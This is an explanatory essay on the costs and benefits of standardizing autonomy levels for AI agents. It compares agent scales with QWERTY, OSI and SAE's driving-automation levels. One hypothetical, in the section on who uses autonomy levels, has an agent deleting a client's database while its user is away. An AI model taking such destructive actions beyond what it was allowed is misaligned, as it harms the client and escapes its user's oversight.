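# The costs and benefits of standardizing autonomy levels for AI agents early

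## Autonomy levels and what it means to standardize them

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent operates without human involvement, and an autonomy level is a numbered step on a scale that ranks it. Researchers, companies and industry groups have published many scales for agents since 2025, often drawing on the six levels of driving automation. Some people in the field want one scale to become a shared standard soon, so that "Level 3" means the same thing to everyone. Others doubt that anyone yet knows where one level should end and the next begin.

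Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs for software developers. By default it asks the developer to approve each action, but the developer can also turn on full auto-approval, give it a goal and leave it to work for an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that customers used both modes. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. The median stretch of work between stops lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, so an hour of unattended work was still unusual.

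The same agent product can have different autonomy levels depending on how it is used. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), by the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes six levels, from 0 to 5. A coding assistant that submits each action for approval is at Level 1. It moves to Level 2 if the developer approves a whole plan and lets it carry the plan out, and to Level 3 if it makes its own decisions inside set boundaries. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) presents a scale made for coding agents, on which asking first is also Level 1 and working alone towards a goal is Level 3. Because the level varies with use, Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the model's behavior, the user's habits and the product's design. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) is more specific still.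 Its scale for medical software grades a task together with an action, in the workflow where it happens.

Even one session can be hard to assign to a single autonomy level, because an agent may have more autonomy in execution than in planning. According to Osmani's account of a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude did about 80% of the execution.

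Buyers, developers, insurers, regulators and courts would use autonomy levels for different purposes. A buyer wants to know the product's level at its default settings. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes guidance under which companies should require disclosure of autonomy levels when they assess an agent. A developer would use the level to choose safeguards, such as an approval prompt for an agent that asks before acting, or hard limits and a kill switch for one that doesn't. An insurer cares less about the product than about how the customer has configured it, and a regulator needs a threshold above which some duty applies. If an agent deletes a client's database while its user is away, a court has to decide whether the user should have been watching. The court needs to know the level at which the agent was running at the time,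 which a product label can't show.

### Why autonomy and capability come apart

Capability means what a system can do, regardless of what anyone allows it to do unsupervised. When a developer turns off Claude Code's permission prompts, its capability doesn't change, because the model and the tools are the same. The only difference is that a person no longer approves its actions.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale of five user roles on the distinction between autonomy and capability. They treat autonomy as a design decision, which a developer can change while the model, tools and environment stay constant. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their example of a highly autonomous agent with little capability is one that can only call a calculator but works through sums in the background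 all day, unsupervised.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. Grading by capability alone would overstate the autonomy of its two example agents, both from the oil company ExxonMobil. The first finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and launches a repair job. It is C4 and could technically run at A4, where humans set the goal and stop supervising the steps. The company runs it at A3, under supervision, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data systems downstream. The second agent helps engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 and could act under supervision, but the company holds it at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

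Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each new model that we would expect if capability alone were responsible. Anthropic acknowledges that run length is a rough proxy for autonomy, and its mix of users was also changing during this period.

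Researchers disagree about how closely capability and autonomy are linked. Zheng and colleagues limit an agent's permitted autonomy by its capability, so an agent as simple as the calculator could never be assigned either of their top two levels, however harmless its work. Feng and colleagues set no such limit. Unlike most other authors, they define autonomy by the involvement of the *user*, who may be another AI agent. A coding agent that takes orders from a second agent and checks with it at every step therefore has little autonomy by their definition but a great deal by the one at the start of this section.

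A scale becomes a taxonomy when it has rules for sorting things into its categories, and the rules are harder to write than the categories. At Reavis's Level 3, an agent might be able to act freely on test systems but not on live ones, or to approve expenses up to $1,000. Such limits help define its operating domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The fallback is what happens, and who acts, when the system fails or leaves that domain. At Level 3, the agent stops and asks a person. To confirm that an agent belongs at this level, somebody would have to inspect the limits, check that software enforces them and see whether the agent does stop. Reavis doesn't specify how such an audit would work. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent grades, but they leave the question of how much reviewers' judgments vary to future work. Liu and Liu also ask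 for independent tests of agreement.

### How a standard comes about

A standard is a published specification that many parties agree to use, or have to use. The most formal way to create one is through a standards body such as ISO, IEC or ITU, which issues standards through national or member votes. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, the process starts with a three-month ballot on the proposal in the relevant committee. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text, and the committee comments on it until it reaches consensus. All of ISO's full member bodies then have three months to vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.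 A final yes-or-no ballot with the same thresholds takes two more months.

The three ballots take eight months in total, not counting drafting. The quarter rule also lets a fairly small group of countries send a text back, so a scale that passes either has broad support or contains little that countries would dispute.

A consortium is a group of companies and other members that writes specifications outside the formal standards bodies. It can set its own pace, though outsiders may have no vote. Reavis suggests something similar when he offers to develop his levels within the Cloud Security Alliance's research community.

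Government guidance can spread without being binding. Zheng and colleagues explain that ExxonMobil built its internal AI rules on the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Their autonomy levels extend those rules. A dominant product can also set a standard without a committee. If most programmers learn what an agent is from one or two tools, the settings menus of those tools may become their scale. But the market leaders don't yet share even a definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's depends on whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

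A standard from any of these sources can become part of the law. Legislators and agencies sometimes cite an outside standard instead of writing their own text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The citation may cover a fixed edition or include the publisher's later amendments, and the difference matters a lot for a young technology. US federal agencies must cite a fixed edition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits an incorporation to the approved edition and excludes future revisions, and the current text on the government's eCFR site requires the agency to state the title, date and edition. If a US agency cited the 2027 edition of an agent scale and the publisher redefined Level 3 in 2028, the regulation would keep the old definition until the agency amended it, while engineers adopted the new one.

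### Vocabulary, levels and duties

Standardizing autonomy levels can mean agreeing on definitions, such as what counts as an agent, what autonomy is, and whose involvement matters. It can also mean setting the number of levels and the boundaries between them, or setting the legal duties that attach to each level, such as keeping logs or having a person on call.

These need not happen together, and in practice they haven't. A March 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, gives the OECD expert group's working definition of AI agents but leaves typologies by level of autonomy for later work. Zheng and colleagues want shared definitions and a firm separation between capability and permission, but they would let the number of levels vary. Another company might merge C1 with C2, or add a level for systems that improve themselves.

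Reavis would attach duties to each level, though only inside a company. A business owner might approve a Level 1 agent and review it once a year, whereas a Level 4 agent would need an executive's approval and perhaps a weekly review. Anthropic argues that it is too early for the law to prescribe how people must oversee agents, for instance by approving every action, because its experienced users approve less and interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down, so independent confirmation of this result would be useful. Its argument concerns only duties, so one could accept it and still want common definitions now.

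A glossary can define autonomy without a scale of levels, and a scale can exist without any law that refers to it. But a scale depends on an agreed meaning of autonomy, and a legal duty for Level 3 agents depends on a scale that includes Level 3. Mistakes probably also get harder to correct at each step from definition to scale to law. A committee can correct a definition in its next edition. If it moves a boundary between levels, companies have to regrade products they have already sold, and once legal duties depend on that boundary, someone stands to lose money from the change and will oppose it.

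### The question, and how things stand in late 2026

A common scale for AI agents could be fixed now or left open while the technology changes, and the better choice may differ for the words, the levels and the duties.

The case for early agreement starts from present confusion. *Data Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of one term for both simple database chatbots and products that vendors market as fully autonomous "AI data scientists". With a shared scale, buyers could compare the two, regulators could specify each party's obligations, and others could check whether a vendor was overselling a Level 1 tool. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organizations deploying agents have no formal classification at all. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to type a prompt because they couldn't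 tell how far the agent would go. Standards also have network effects, meaning that each user gains when others use the same standard, so a decent scale that everyone uses may be worth more than six better ones.

But if people draw categories before they know which differences matter, they may sort agents by the wrong ones. Those categories would then persist through lock-in, where a standard survives because switching is costly, even if a better one exists. For example, the programmer Steve Yegge had a popular ladder for AI coding, from no AI at the bottom to building your own orchestrator of agents at the top. Osmani thinks it was a fairly good proxy for risk in early 2026, but by July he found that a single rung conflated how far one agent goes alone with how well a person coordinates many. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025) argues more broadly that fixed categories are poorly suited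 to tracking shifts in trust as authority moves between people and machines. One response is to replace the single level with a profile, which scores a system on several separate dimensions; *ASTELD* (2026) uses six.

Zheng and colleagues reply that levels should outlast changes in the technology if they describe observable behavior and decision-making authority rather than model details. This answers part of the worry, but Yegge's ladder was also about how people work with agents, and it was out of date within months. However, it was an informal yardstick for programmers and was never meant to last.

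No scale for agents has become the common reference. Two more appeared in November 2026, one from Liu and Liu and one in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which explicitly makes no claim that its levels are universal. Both run from A0 to A4, and in both an A2 system acts once a human has approved, whereas at ExxonMobil an A2 agent doesn't act at all. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents, while Liu and Liu have five. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) shows a little convergence, since it uses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues and adds no rival scale.

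*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists ISO, IEEE and the ITU's standards arm among the organizations working on different parts of AI. In July, the ITU announced a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, as reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026). The vocabulary in official texts is still unsettled. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how an agent is built.

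Meanwhile, companies are deploying agents. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) looked at 31 organizations that report under the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents and 20 describe specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight say they assess the whole system, including its tools, data and connections, as well as the model.

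## Keyboards and network protocols: how early standards lock in

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is the usual example of an early choice that lasted after the reasons for it were gone. Economists cite it as a case of path dependence, in which a technology's outcome depends on the order of past events, including minor ones. They disagree about what it proves, mostly because they disagree about whether QWERTY was any worse than the competing layouts.

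### The QWERTY dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal bars, which swung up to print letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout within months. One of their changes put the R in the top row, which let a salesman type "TYPE WRITER" using only that row.

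QWERTY's position was weak at first. At the start of the 1880s the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were finding ways to build typewriters without typebars, which could jam. Two of these rivals, Hammond and Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard with the home row DHIATENSOR, whose letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

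David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and developed around Remington's keyboard. A typist who had memorized one layout needed a machine that used it. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, beginners had more reason to learn QWERTY, and the supply of trained typists gave other offices a reason to buy the same machines. Rearranging keys cost less than retraining typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David calls these causes technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and the quasi-irreversibility of investment.

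David explained why QWERTY lasted, but he also thought that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited a layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. Its users held most of the world's speed-typing records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s had reportedly shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). In *Typing Errors* (1996), a retelling for general readers in Reason, they describe a long search for the Navy report, which ended when a copy turned up at Dvorak International.

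The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout and given 18 others more training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% after 83 hours and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the experimenters calculated the Dvorak group's gain by comparing the first test with the last, and the QWERTY group's by comparing the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on the layout and was the Navy's top expert on time and motion studies during the war, and by one account he ran the experiment himself.

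In the 1950s the US General Services Administration commissioned another test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. Strong then kept training them alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. He concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

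Strong's groups were small too, and Liebowitz and Margolis were openly arguing against government intervention in technology markets. Dvorak's layout may still have a modest advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and measured a 4.0% advantage for Dvorak. If this gain carried over to ordinary typing and retraining took 100 hours, as in Strong's test, a typist would need about 2,500 hours of typing, more than a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. It would be reasonable not to retrain under those conditions, but it would be a serious market failure if typists could have made up the time in ten days and everyone had ignored the opportunity.

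Laboratory evidence also favors the skeptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether participants in experimental markets would stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it. But people in a laboratory don't have years of habit to unlearn, and habit was central to David's explanation. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, were still correcting what they regard as misconceptions that David's article spread.

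QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can persist once people have built skills around it, but it gives little reason to think that early standards tend to be bad.

### When lock-in is a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three kinds of path dependence that people had been treating as one. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have known of a better option and could feasibly have taken it, but didn't.

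Only the third-degree case involves an avoidable error that better policy could have corrected. An alternative standard counts as better only if its benefits exceed the cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to switch together. By accepting the ten-day payback, David was claiming that the keyboard market had failed in this way, so his argument depended heavily on the Navy report.

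The same test applies to autonomy levels for AI agents. Whether a scale starts at 0 or 1 makes no lasting difference. A committee might draw a boundary according to how often an agent asks for approval, and later discover that the frequency of these requests has little to do with accidents. That would be damaging, but if the evidence didn't exist when the committee met, it wouldn't be anyone's mistake. It is harder to excuse a committee that knows its evidence is poor. If its members expect much better data within two years and could publish a provisional scale in the meantime, adopting a permanent one looks like an avoidable error, unless waiting would do serious harm.

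### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur models how a standard can win without being better. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order and each make one permanent choice. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone also gains something from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose, which is the simplest form of network effect.

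An adopter might value B at 10 points and A at 6, and gain 0.5 points for each existing user of the one they choose. This adopter would prefer A only if it had at least nine more users than B.

| Users of A | Users of B | A's lead | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 15 | B |
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 18 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 15 | tie |
| 19 | 10 | 9 | 15.5 | 15 | A |

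*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the tipping point by dividing the strength of the preference by the gain per user, which gives 4 / 0.5 = 8. Once A leads by more than 8 users, even people who prefer B pick A, so A's lead grows with every arrival and B never gets another adopter.

Until the market locks in, A's lead rises or falls by one with each new adopter, like a running count of heads minus tails. If the two groups of adopters have mirror-image preferences, lock-in occurs as soon as either technology leads by 9, assuming that adopters who find the two equally good stick with their original preference. From an even start, this takes 9 × 9 = 81 adopters on average, and each technology has a 50% chance of winning. If A is three users ahead, its chance is (3 + 9) / 18, or two in three.

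Lock-in happens later when the network effect is weaker. With a gain of only 0.1 points per user, the tipping point is a lead of 40, and lock-in takes about 1,700 adopters on average. People would have much longer to find out which option suited them. How early a scale for autonomy levels locks in therefore depends on how much a company gains from using the same scale as everyone else. That gain is probably modest while the scale appears only in blog posts and internal policies, and much larger once customers ask for a level in their tenders.

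Subsidies don't easily reverse lock-in. When A leads by 20, an adopter who prefers B is still 6 points better off with A, so a government would have to pay that person more than 6 points to choose B. After one more adoption of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 6.5 points. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur warned that a small subsidy would fail to revive the losing technology and a large one would drive out the winning one.

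Liebowitz and Margolis object that this leaves out what people know and what owners can do. In an example of Arthur's that they discuss, technology A has a higher payoff at first, but technology B has a higher payoff for everyone once it has over 30 users. If adopters expect a large market and can see those payoffs, they can all choose B from the start. If only B's owner knows, the owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. If nobody knows, adopters who choose A aren't making an avoidable error.

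This is a good answer for video recorders, their main case, where Sony and JVC each had a format to promote and money to spend on it. It works less well for a scale of autonomy levels, which has an author and perhaps a sponsor, but hardly anyone could charge enough for a better scale to cover paying early users to adopt it. Foresight matters more. Arthur noted that people choosing between standards consider how many others will use each one, as well as how many already do, so even a poorly founded expectation can fulfill itself. If enough companies believe that ISO will adopt a certain scale, they may start using it before ISO has voted.

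The 1983 paper also describes lock-in that needs no random events, which Arthur considered the most common real case. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to the technology. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and Britain's narrow railway gauge. This seems closer to the danger for AI agents than QWERTY does. A scale written in 2026 could describe that year's agents accurately but fit those of 2030 badly.

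### Excess inertia and excess momentum

In Arthur's model nobody ever switches. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied what happens when a better standard arrives and users can only move to it gradually. The early switchers lose the most, because for a while they are incompatible with everyone else. So a group may keep the old standard even though all its members would be better off with the new one. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

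Suppose that 40 companies grade their agents on one scale, and each gains 0.5 points from every other company that uses it. A new scale would be worth 4 points more to each company. The first company to switch would gain 4 points but lose 39 × 0.5 = 19.5, so it doesn't switch. If all 40 switched together, each would be 4 points better off. Railways have had the same problem with track gauge. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that established lines are reluctant to change their gauge unless their neighbors do too.

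Excess momentum is the opposite error, in which a market moves to a new standard too readily. Newcomers choose the new standard because it suits them, and they ignore the loss to existing users, whose network stops growing. A hospital that had spent two years fitting its procedures to one autonomy scale could find that its new suppliers all used another. Both errors are possible in the same market, and Farrell and Saloner add that announcing a product before it exists can determine whether the market switches. Announcing a forthcoming standard could have the same effect by giving buyers a reason to wait.

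A late change to a better scale isn't always good, and a coordinated change is much easier than a gradual one. A formal standards body has an advantage here because it can set a date when a new edition replaces the old one.

### Open Systems Interconnection

QWERTY became a standard through sales, but in computer networking, official committees tried to write the standard in advance. In *The Internet That Wasn't*, Russell (2013) tells the history of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a plan from the late 1970s for a comprehensive set of network standards. If OSI had worked, the internet as we know it would never have appeared.

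In 1984 ISO published the framework for OSI as ISO 7498. It divides the work of a network into seven layers:

1. The physical layer carries bits over a wire or radio link.
2. The data link layer moves data between neighboring devices.
3. The network layer finds a route across many devices.
4. The transport layer gets data from one end of the route to the other.
5. The session layer opens, manages and closes a conversation between two programs.
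6. The presentation layer converts data into a format that both programs can read.
7. The application layer provides services such as email and file transfer.

ISO 7498 was a taxonomy of functions. To build a working network, committees also had to write protocols for each layer, the exact rules by which two machines exchange messages. ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, had switched to a rival set of protocols, TCP/IP, on January 1, 1983, before ISO 7498 came out.

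The US government then used its purchasing power to promote OSI. GOSIP, a 1988 federal standard, required agencies to specify OSI protocols when they bought new networking products from August 1990. They could buy TCP/IP as well, and many did. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement and let agencies choose other protocols, including TCP/IP. By then TCP/IP had won, and *Protocol Wars* recounts that most of the other protocols have since disappeared.

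People who were there give different reasons for OSI's defeat. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) considers Russell's account pretty accurate but thinks it dwells too much on the delays and bargaining of the standards process. Chiappa thinks TCP/IP's head start in users was "a really Big Deal", because a bigger network lets each user reach more people. This fits Arthur's model well. TCP/IP was ahead before OSI had much to offer, and the purchasing rule gave OSI only a little help because it also let agencies buy TCP/IP.

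The two also differ on how open the contest still was. In 1992 the internet's standards community was comparing candidates to replace its basic addressing protocol, including CLNP, which came from OSI. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, another message to the same list, disputes Russell's account of this episode. Crocker, who sat on one of the steering groups, thought CLNP had a reasonable chance. Then a senior board selected it before the community had finished its evaluation, and engineers who already resented the board's authority revolted. If Crocker is right, choosing early hurt a candidate that might have won on its merits.

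OSI's vocabulary did much better than its protocols. PC Gamer's *The internet as we know it emerged out of the protocol wars* notes that teachers still use the OSI model to explain networks that run on TCP/IP. Engineers talk about "layer 2 switches" and "layer 7 firewalls", although the usual description of TCP/IP has only four layers. A set of categories can evidently remain in use after the products it was written for have failed.

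That is encouraging for anyone who wants to agree on terms for AI agents now, since the terms needn't depend on predicting which agents will succeed. But the categories' survival doesn't show that they were all good. A Harvard instructor's blog post, also called *OSI*, describes the separate session and presentation layers as a "poster child for unhelpful complexity". The instructor could see why a network needs separate network and transport layers, but never why every network should separate the session and presentation layers.

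The OSI model's weak layers have lasted for over 40 years, probably partly because the layers are numbered. If ISO merged layers 5, 6 and 7, the "layer 7" in textbooks and product descriptions would become layer 5. Similarly, anyone who adds a level between 2 and 3 on a numbered autonomy scale has to renumber every level above it or use an awkward label such as 2.5.

The two extra layers have done little damage, mainly because engineers can ignore them without breaking a law or losing a contract. Vendors also gain nothing by claiming to be on a higher layer, since the layers aren't a ranking, whereas autonomy levels are. Some people also want to attach legal duties to autonomy levels. The OSI case therefore supports early agreement on descriptive terms much more than on levels with consequences.

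### How categories harden

One could object that keyboards and networks are the wrong comparison because replacing machines costs money, whereas a committee can redefine "Level 3" by editing a sentence.

In the QWERTY case, however, the machines were cheap to convert. Resoldering a typewriter to a new layout cost about $5 in the 1930s, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, while Strong's typists needed some 100 hours to relearn. The typists' knowledge held the standard in place. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends the point to organizations, whose internal codes and channels of information resemble durable equipment. A company that has trained its staff to report, approve and escalate by autonomy level has made an investment of this kind, even if the scale itself was free.

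Categories also become harder to change when other documents rely on them. Statutes and regulations are the clearest case, since a law that cites a fixed edition of a standard keeps the old boundary until somebody amends the law. Even GOSIP, a purchasing rule that the government could change without a vote in Congress, stayed in force for almost five years while the market adopted competing protocols.

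Private contracts can have a similar effect. A software supplier might promise that its agent will run at Level 2 or below for three years. If the definition of Level 2 changes in the second year, the parties have to renegotiate or keep using the old definition. Lawyers also copy clauses from old contracts into new ones, so an outdated definition could outlast the contract it was written for.

Insurers would depend on the levels in another way, because pricing a policy for Level 3 agents requires a record of what Level 3 agents have cost in claims. If the boundary of Level 3 moves, the old claims describe a different group of agents, and the insurer has to regrade them or start collecting again. An insurer with a longer record would lose more from the change.

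A test suite turns the definition of an autonomy level into software and laboratory procedures that show whether an agent meets it. For example, a test might check that an agent stops and asks a person when it reaches a spending limit. If the definition changes, the tests must change too, and products that passed the old tests may need new certificates. Test laboratories and companies that already hold certificates would therefore have reasons to resist a new definition.

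Product labels would be harder to change than they look, even though a vendor can update a web page overnight. Buyers would remember what a label used to mean, so "Level 3" would have two meanings for a while. Vendors whose products dropped a level would also object.

There is little direct evidence on how strong these effects are for taxonomies. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, a reference article on law and economics, found no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, but acknowledged that less is known outside them. Contracts, insurance and voluntary labels belong mostly to the market, where a company that would profit from a better scale can at least try to pay others to switch, which it can't do when a statute sets the scale. The most persuasive reply to David therefore applies least to levels written into law.

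## Driving automation: how the six levels were made

Cars are a closer parallel to AI agents than keyboards or networks, because lawyers and engineers defined levels of driving automation before anyone could buy most of the systems they described. The scale in common use has six levels, from 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, publishes it as J3016. SAE took most of the levels from a German legal study, and for a few years its scale competed with one from the US government.

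### Three competing scales

Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (2012), asked how German law would treat cars that partly or fully drove themselves. They were a project group of the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). Liability depends on what the driver is supposed to be doing, so the group invented fictional systems and sorted them by the tasks left to the driver. A "motorway assistant" steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch it constantly. A "motorway chauffeur" lets the driver look away, but the driver must take over when it gives a warning. A "motorway pilot" also gives a warning, but it brakes to a standstill if the driver doesn't respond. The group called these three degrees partial, high and full automation. Ordinary driving and simple driver assistance were the other two, making five in total.

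The table of degrees is dated September 6, 2010. The group thought that full automation fit for public traffic was "currently not in view", and cited an expectation that it might not come before 2050. Even the motorway assistant would have been illegal at motorway speeds, because an international regulation required automatic steering to switch off above about 12 km/h.

In May 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set out its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. Several states had passed laws allowing self-driving cars under certain conditions and had asked the agency how to test the cars safely. NHTSA also wanted to clear up confusion among self-driving, crash-avoidance systems and radio links between cars.

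SAE International followed in January 2014 with the first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems*. Its task force had reviewed the BASt levels and discussed them with the institute. One of the task force's principles was to start from existing work and change only what was necessary, so it largely adopted those levels and added a sixth, for a system that can drive wherever a person can.

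| What the system does | BASt (2012) | NHTSA (2013) | SAE (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or speed control | Driver only | 0 | 0 |
| Steers or controls speed | Assisted | 1 | 1 |
| Does both while the driver watches the road | Partial automation | 2 | 2 |
| Drives, but needs a person to take over when asked | High automation | 3 | 3 |
| Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Full automation | 4, if it covers a whole trip | 4 |
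| Drives anywhere a person could | No category | 4 | 5 |

NHTSA's and J3016's levels sometimes differ even where their numbers match. NHTSA put electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, at Level 1. US law had required it on all new light vehicles since the 2011 model year, so every new American car was at least at Level 1 on NHTSA's scale. J3016 doesn't count stability control as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment, so a car with stability control and no other aids is at Level 0 on that scale.

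The two scales also differ near the top. SAE puts the fictional motorway pilot, which can stop safely without the driver, at Level 4. NHTSA's Level 4 required the system to drive the whole trip, which the motorway pilot doesn't do. It doesn't fit NHTSA's Level 3 well either, since that level relied on a driver who was available to take over.

*Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from an industry research consortium, lists all three scales among those that organizations worldwide were considering. NHTSA still used its own level numbers in its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016). That September, its parent department, the U.S. Department of Transportation, adopted SAE's definitions in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) because, it said, multiple definitions had created a need for standardization. Under the policy, manufacturers would classify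 their own systems. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, NHTSA would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed.

NHTSA's scale had lasted 40 months. Dropping it was probably easy, because it appeared in a statement of recommendations and very few cars at the upper levels needed regrading. Having three scales at once caused some confusion, but it also gave SAE a tested draft to borrow from and didn't stop the US government from settling on one scale later.

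### How J3016 sorts a feature

J3016 grades driving features, such as adaptive cruise control, by how they share the driving with a person. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to events on the road. It doesn't include choosing a destination or deciding when to leave. The current method is easiest to follow in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts features by five questions:

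1. Does the feature steer or control speed continuously, responding to what happens around the car? If not, it is at Level 0 (No Driving Automation). Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because it acts only briefly. So is conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed without responding to traffic.
2. Does it steer and control speed at the same time? If it does only one of these, it is at Level 1 (Driver Assistance).
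3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that matters? If the driver has to do part of this, it is at Level 2 (Partial Driving Automation).
4. Does it handle the fallback when something fails or when it is about to leave its operating domain? If it relies on a person to take over, it is at Level 3 (Conditional Driving Automation).
5. Is its operating domain limited? If so, it is at Level 4 (High Driving Automation). If not, it is at Level 5 (Full Driving Automation).

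Each question comes up only if the answer to the previous one was yes (or, for the last question, if the feature passed the fallback test), so five questions produce six levels. At Levels 4 and 5, the fallback must end in what SAE calls a minimal risk condition. For example, the car might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for roadside assistance.

Suppose a car continuously steers to stay in the middle of a highway lane and adjusts its speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It recognizes only some events, so it might follow the lane markings perfectly and still miss a mattress on the road. Because the driver has to supervise it constantly to catch such hazards, this is a Level 2 feature. SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), gives this combination of lane centering and adaptive cruise control as an example of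 Level 2.

If the driver switches off the cruise control and leaves the lane centering on, the car drops from Level 2 to Level 1. A simpler aid that only nudges the car back when it drifts is at Level 0. Drivers might use the name "lane keeping" for systems at all three levels.

A driverless taxi confined to one city steers, controls its speed and watches the road, and it can pull over without a passenger's help if a sensor fails. Its operating domain is limited to the city, so it is at Level 4 rather than Level 5, and adding ten more cities wouldn't change that. SAE's chart lists a local driverless taxi at Level 4, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, puts Waymo's cars there too. If the taxi sometimes depended on a remote operator to take over after a failure, it would be at Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

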